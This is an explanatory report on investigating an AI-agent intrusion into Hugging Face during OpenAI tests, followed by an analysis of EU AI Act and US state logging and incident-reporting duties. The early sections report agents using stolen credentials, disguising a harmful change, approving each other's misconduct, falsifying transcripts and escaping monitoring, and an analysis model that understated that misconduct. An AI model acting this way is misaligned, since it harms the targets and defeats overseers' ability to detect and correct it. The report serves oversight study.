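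Some of the errors made the agents' behaviour look less harmful than it was. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private programs, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to check, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

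GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The collection included 122 of its own transcripts, so the model was partly reporting on its own possible misconduct. The researchers did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading about agents that worked together against the rules could encourage it to do the same.

Hugging Face was luckier, because it did not know which model was behind the attack when it chose GLM-5.2 and could have chosen the same model by accident.

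A sensible precaution would be to have a second model, from a different company, read some of the same transcripts. This would also give an estimate of how much both had missed. If the two models make their mistakes independently:

**estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both**

Suppose one model finds 80 cases of deception and the other finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 cases. Together the models have found 92, so about 8 are missing. Two models will tend to miss the same subtle cases, which makes the estimate too low, so people should also read a random sample in full. OpenAI might have objected to a rival's model reading its agents' reasoning, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

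The team judged that a similar inquiry by hand, without AI, would have been completely infeasible in the time available. But it also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

These investigations only partly address the worry of reliability engineers such as Hochstein, who expects AI responders to make some faults worse by trying to repair them. In both investigations the AI's main job was to read records, where a mistake can mislead people but doesn't break anything. Hugging Face's success with log analysis is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that an AI system could safely choose which servers to switch off. Lee wants companies to authorize named people in advance to shut agents down.

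### Who gets to investigate

Outsiders wanted answers quickly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study them. In an update on July 29, OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as its outside reviewers.

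Wijk and colleagues praise the access they received and call the exercise "an excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, let the team question nine of its researchers, and twice invited the team back after being told that the data were inadequate. Without the third visit, the inquiry would have been based on about 30% of the relevant activity. METR also took no payment apart from the computing credits, whereas Cruise was a client of the law firm that investigated its crash.

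The terms still favoured OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It also limited the team to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. An earlier private version had more than a hundred, and the published report paraphrases many of the rest. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions except where the report says so. But it also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its decisions about wording and redactions. The disclosure is unusually honest, but it is also a reason for caution, because investigators who depend on invitations may lose future ones by being harsh.

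The limits on scope matter more than the redactions. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13 and addressed seven agreed questions, nearly all about the agents. It left out the message boards during training in May, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems after July 13, whether the agents attacked other targets for other reasons, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The team also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

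As a result, nobody independent has published a check on the operators' part of the story. The advice of June 27, the decision to resume testing on July 7 and the hours before the shutdown on July 19 all come from OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it. The account includes several embarrassing facts, which counts in its favour, but it has no interviews with the people on call, which would be the best evidence of why they thought the run could continue. The Kemeny Commission had such testimony from the crew at Three Mile Island.

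Schneier asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. In such a case, a court could order the company to hand over records that METR and Redwood could only request.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. In August it announced wider use of these programs and new rules for responding to alerts.

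| Change | Stage on August 26 | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring of the reasoning and actions of capable models in training and tests that use tools | Required | Nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym agents' reasoning |
| Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use | The advice on June 27 that the run need not stop |
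| Rules on which behaviour staff must report, to whom, and who can stop or restart a run | Partly in development | What staff saw in May and June did not reach the leaders in July |
| A tool that stops every run of a given test or type of agent | In development | The slow shutdown on July 19 |
| An automatic stop if nobody answers a page | In development | Alerts at night and on weekends |

The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must pause the work, which is safer even if nobody yet understands what is happening. Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown suits a test well, because stopping a test costs money and delays work but doesn't cut off anyone's electricity.

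OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes to investigate, a severe alert should lead to a pause within an hour. On July 19 that would have meant a pause by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. Agents working at the average rate at Hugging Face would still carry out about 160 actions in that hour.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so a fair test would use behaviour that the designers had not seen.

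False alarms could also weaken the new rules. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. With 30,000 agents and one false severe alert per 1,000 agents, staff would be paged 30 times and, at half an hour per alert, spend 15 hours investigating. People paged that often will start to assume that the next alert is false too. At one false alert per 10,000 agents, staff would be paged three times, which a team could manage.

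When OpenAI announced the changes, it was slowly restarting some research under the new controls and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Its strictest monitoring rule covers all tool-using work by Astra-class models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more capable than the models that escaped monitoring in July.

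## Legal duties to keep logs: the EU AI Act and American state laws

OpenAI wrote its own new monitoring rules and can change them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require companies to keep records of AI systems or report their failures. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed logging rules, but the main ones do not apply until December 2027. The American laws cover developers of the most powerful models and require them to report incidents but not to keep logs.

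### Which controllers the EU rules cover

The logging rules apply only to what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, so a controller must first count as an AI system. AGORA's archived copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A device that only follows rules written by people does not infer in this sense. The furnace's pump controller, the relays in Ohio and MCAS would probably all fall outside the Act.

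The system must also appear on one of two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and its entry on infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (SpringLex, 2024). Annex I lists products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, factory machinery are in a separate part of Annex I. The Act's logging articles do not apply to them directly, but the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into their safety laws.

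A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission published draft guidelines on terms like this on May 19, 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

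The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, for example, but not a program that forecasts electricity demand. It also exempts a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, partly because a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning does not account for a missing warning, which misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. Under the draft, an AI warning tool that failed in the same way might not have to keep a log. Yet a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns does count as high-risk, and it is hard to distinguish from the exempt one.

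### The dates now in force

The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, and to Annex I products a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, which became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

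| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging, instructions, oversight and retention for Annex III systems, such as grid controllers | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |
| Reports of serious incidents | August 2, 2026, at least on paper |

The last date is odd because the reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendment did not postpone. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply to any system until December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect before then.

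Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but this exemption excludes systems intended for public authorities. It applies to a whole type of system, so if one unit was sold before the deadline, identical units sold later are exempt too. A private grid company could install a controller with no log in 2035 if the maker had sold the first one in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design. AI software tends to change more often than that, so the exemption may matter less in practice.

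The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the public draft stage in 2025. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally lists a European standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Without a listed standard, each company has to decide what an adequate log contains.

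### A controller that cuts power to a district

Suppose a private grid company uses an AI system to protect a large transformer. The system reads the transformer's temperature, its load and the weather, and estimates the chance of a fire in the next ten minutes. If the estimate passes 90%, the system disconnects Northside, a district of 9,000 homes. Its purpose is to prevent danger to people and property, so it is very likely a safety component. The Act calls the manufacturer the provider and the grid company the deployer. (It also uses "operator" for both companies, but here the operator is still the person in the control room.)

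One freezing evening the temperature sensor sticks at 141°C, and the controller writes this log.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:42:10 | Transformer 141°C, load 62%, outdoor temperature −4°C |
| 18:42:11 | Estimated fire risk 93%, limit 90% |
| 18:42:11 | Command sent: disconnect Northside |
| 18:42:12 | Northside breaker reports open |
| 18:51:40 | Operator 7 reconnects Northside |
| 18:51:42 | Estimated fire risk 93%. Command sent: disconnect Northside |

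Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. This log might well comply, but a shorter one without the first two entries might too, since the article doesn't list what most logs must contain.

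The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For that, the log must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. The law is more specific about face matching than about a machine that can cut off 9,000 homes. It also sets no sampling rate or clock accuracy, unlike the rules for car recorders and grid recorders.

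The operator's first question is what the controller is doing, and the log shows this. It records both the command and the breaker's reported position, whereas the light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to a valve.

The operator can only partly answer the second question, why, from the log. It shows a high estimate and a hot transformer, but not which input drove the estimate or whether the sensor is right. The first entry contains a clue, because a transformer at 62% load on a freezing evening should not be that hot. But nothing in the log flags this, so someone has to notice it.

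The operator cannot answer the third question from the log. At 18:42 the log does not show that the controller will disconnect the district again two seconds after anyone reconnects it. One more entry, such as "Will disconnect again while the estimate is above 90%", would have provided this information, but Article 12 does not require it.

### Duties that help during the emergency

A log helps an operator during an emergency only if it appears on a screen in time to act on it, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require that. The duties in three other articles, which cover instructions, oversight and staff, are more useful to operators on shift.

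Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The system must come with instructions covering its known limits, its foreseeable risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. The instructions for the district controller should therefore warn that a faulty temperature sensor can trigger a disconnection. A similar rule for aircraft would have made it hard for Boeing to leave MCAS out of the manuals. But the second MAX crash showed that pilots who have read about a fault can still fail to recover from it.

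Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The district controller probably violates Article 14, because it reverses the operator's decision after two seconds.

A stop button that halted the controller with the breaker open would leave 9,000 homes cold, but halting it with the breaker closed would leave nothing to prevent a fire if the transformer really is overheating. The provider has to work out in advance which state is safe, and that may depend on whether the sensor is accurate. A sensible design would let the operator reconnect the district while a separate, simpler device still monitored the transformer.

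Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It sets no time limit for understanding the system. A regulator could set one by applying the NRC's feasibility test for reactor crews and asking the provider to show that even a slow crew can identify a stuck sensor before the unheated homes become dangerously cold.

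Article 26 requires the grid company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the instructions. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This helps because staff can act before they have a full diagnosis. The article doesn't mention regular practice, which Bainbridge thought operators of reliable systems needed most.

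### Duties that help only afterwards

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, sets the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets the deployer's. Six months would have covered the little over three months CERT Polska spent reconstructing the attack on the heat plant, but not the four years that passed before the plaintiffs in the Tesla case asked for the crash data.

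The duty also covers only logs "under their control". If the district controller stores its log on the manufacturer's servers, the grid company has no log to keep and must ask for a copy. Article 21 lets the authorities obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to an injured resident or to a neighbouring grid company trying to find out what caused a disturbance on its own network.

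Under *Article 73*, the provider must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| What happens in Northside | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| The power returns after three hours and nobody is hurt | Perhaps no report, because the disruption was not irreversible |
| The cold seriously harms a resident's health | 15 days |
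| A resident who depends on a home ventilator dies | 10 days |
| The disruption to the electricity supply is serious and irreversible | 2 days |

The first row shows a weakness, because a near miss can reveal a fault before anyone is harmed. The sensor problem could recur on a colder night at another company that uses the same controller. A provider that is short of time may file an incomplete report first and finish it later. That would have suited Cruise in 2023 better than a confident account that left out the dragging.

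After reporting, the provider must investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause without first telling the authorities. This rule protects evidence, but it would not have saved the controllers' logs at the Polish heat plant, because the plant's own staff, not the manufacturer, reset the controllers.

Electricity may also fall under an exception. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission's draft would treat NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity law, as equivalent for critical infrastructure. But NIS 2 was written for network security, and it may not always cover a controller's mistake when no intruder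 is involved. The exception also depends on the provider's own duties, so a manufacturer that NIS 2 does not cover would still have to report in full.

The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office the power to order companies to keep data and explain their systems. That power doesn't cover the district controller, because the amendments leave critical infrastructure to national authorities.

### California, New York and Illinois

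The three state laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They would not apply to the district controller's manufacturer unless it also trained such a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of incident:

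- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

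New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law also requires published safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York do not require an outside audit.

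Whether the intrusion at Hugging Face had to be reported depends largely on how the law defines an incident. Nobody was hurt, so the deception clause is the part of California's law most likely to apply. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts with passages the agents had falsified, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents were trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If the intrusion counted, and California's 15 days began when OpenAI made the connection on July 20, the report was due by August 4. New York's 72 hours would have ended on July 23. The EU's high-risk rules would not have applied, because they exempt testing before a system goes on the market and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

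None of the three laws requires a log that an outsider can read. The developer sends its own account of the incident, as Cruise did to NHTSA, and the agency has to start from that account. California also exempts the reports from public records requests. A developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full text for five years, but this requirement doesn't give anyone else access to it.

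The Illinois audits may come closest to a duty to keep logs, because an auditor can hardly check a company's conduct without seeing some of its records. The auditors could use the random-sample check that Wijk and colleagues applied to OpenAI's transcripts. A yearly audit can't help during an emergency, but it might reveal beforehand that the logs are incomplete.

### Objections to mandatory logging

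The EU cited cost as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules. The amending law describes their burden as heavier than expected, but attributes this to late standards and slow national authorities rather than to logging. Storage is cheap, since a district controller that writes ten 200-byte entries a second produces about 32 gigabytes of logs in six months, which fits on a memory stick. Paying people to certify the system, write instructions and read the logs costs more. The amendments let smaller companies file simpler technical documentation, but do not excuse them from logging. That seems right, since a small manufacturer's controller can cut off as many homes as a large one's.

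Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs for some systems than for others. Readings from individual homes can show when people are out or asleep, but the district controller needs only the total load. Its log can also identify staff by number, with the names stored elsewhere. Privacy is harder to protect with an AI agent, because investigators need everything it read, which may include medical letters or private messages. Deleting personal details automatically would help, but it might also delete the sentence that explains the agent's action. It is probably safer to restrict who may open the full log and to record each time someone does.

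Companies also worry about trade secrets. A paragraph of Article 25, included in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, already protects these when suppliers share technical information. A competitor would learn little about how a model works from a list of temperatures and breaker commands, but could learn much more from a full chain of thought. That risk justifies showing these records to a regulator in confidence, but it is a poor reason not to keep them.

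The log itself can also help an attacker. Companies can reduce this risk by encrypting the archive and leaving passwords out of the log, but Article 12 doesn't require either. The article also doesn't mention tamper-evident logs, so a log that an intruder can rewrite without detection might still satisfy its wording. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may fill part of this gap.

The most serious objection is that companies will comply only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies, but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs. Some point to an organizational chart as evidence of human oversight, but the chart does not show who may stop the system, what should prompt them to do so, or what they did last time.

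Even an accurate log may omit the most important failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. In the Northside log, "Operator 7 reconnects Northside" does not show whether the operator knew that the controller would undo the command, or thought that a colleague had already switched the controller off. Recording every conversation in the control room would answer this, but would considerably reduce the staff's privacy.

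A drill would test more than either kind of record. Without warning the shift, the company could feed a stuck temperature reading into a training copy of the controller, then measure how long the operator takes to find the fault and check whether the district stays connected. A second team could then try to explain what happened from the log alone. If the operator succeeds but the second team fails, the log needs work. If only the second team succeeds, the log is good but the control room is not ready for a real emergency.
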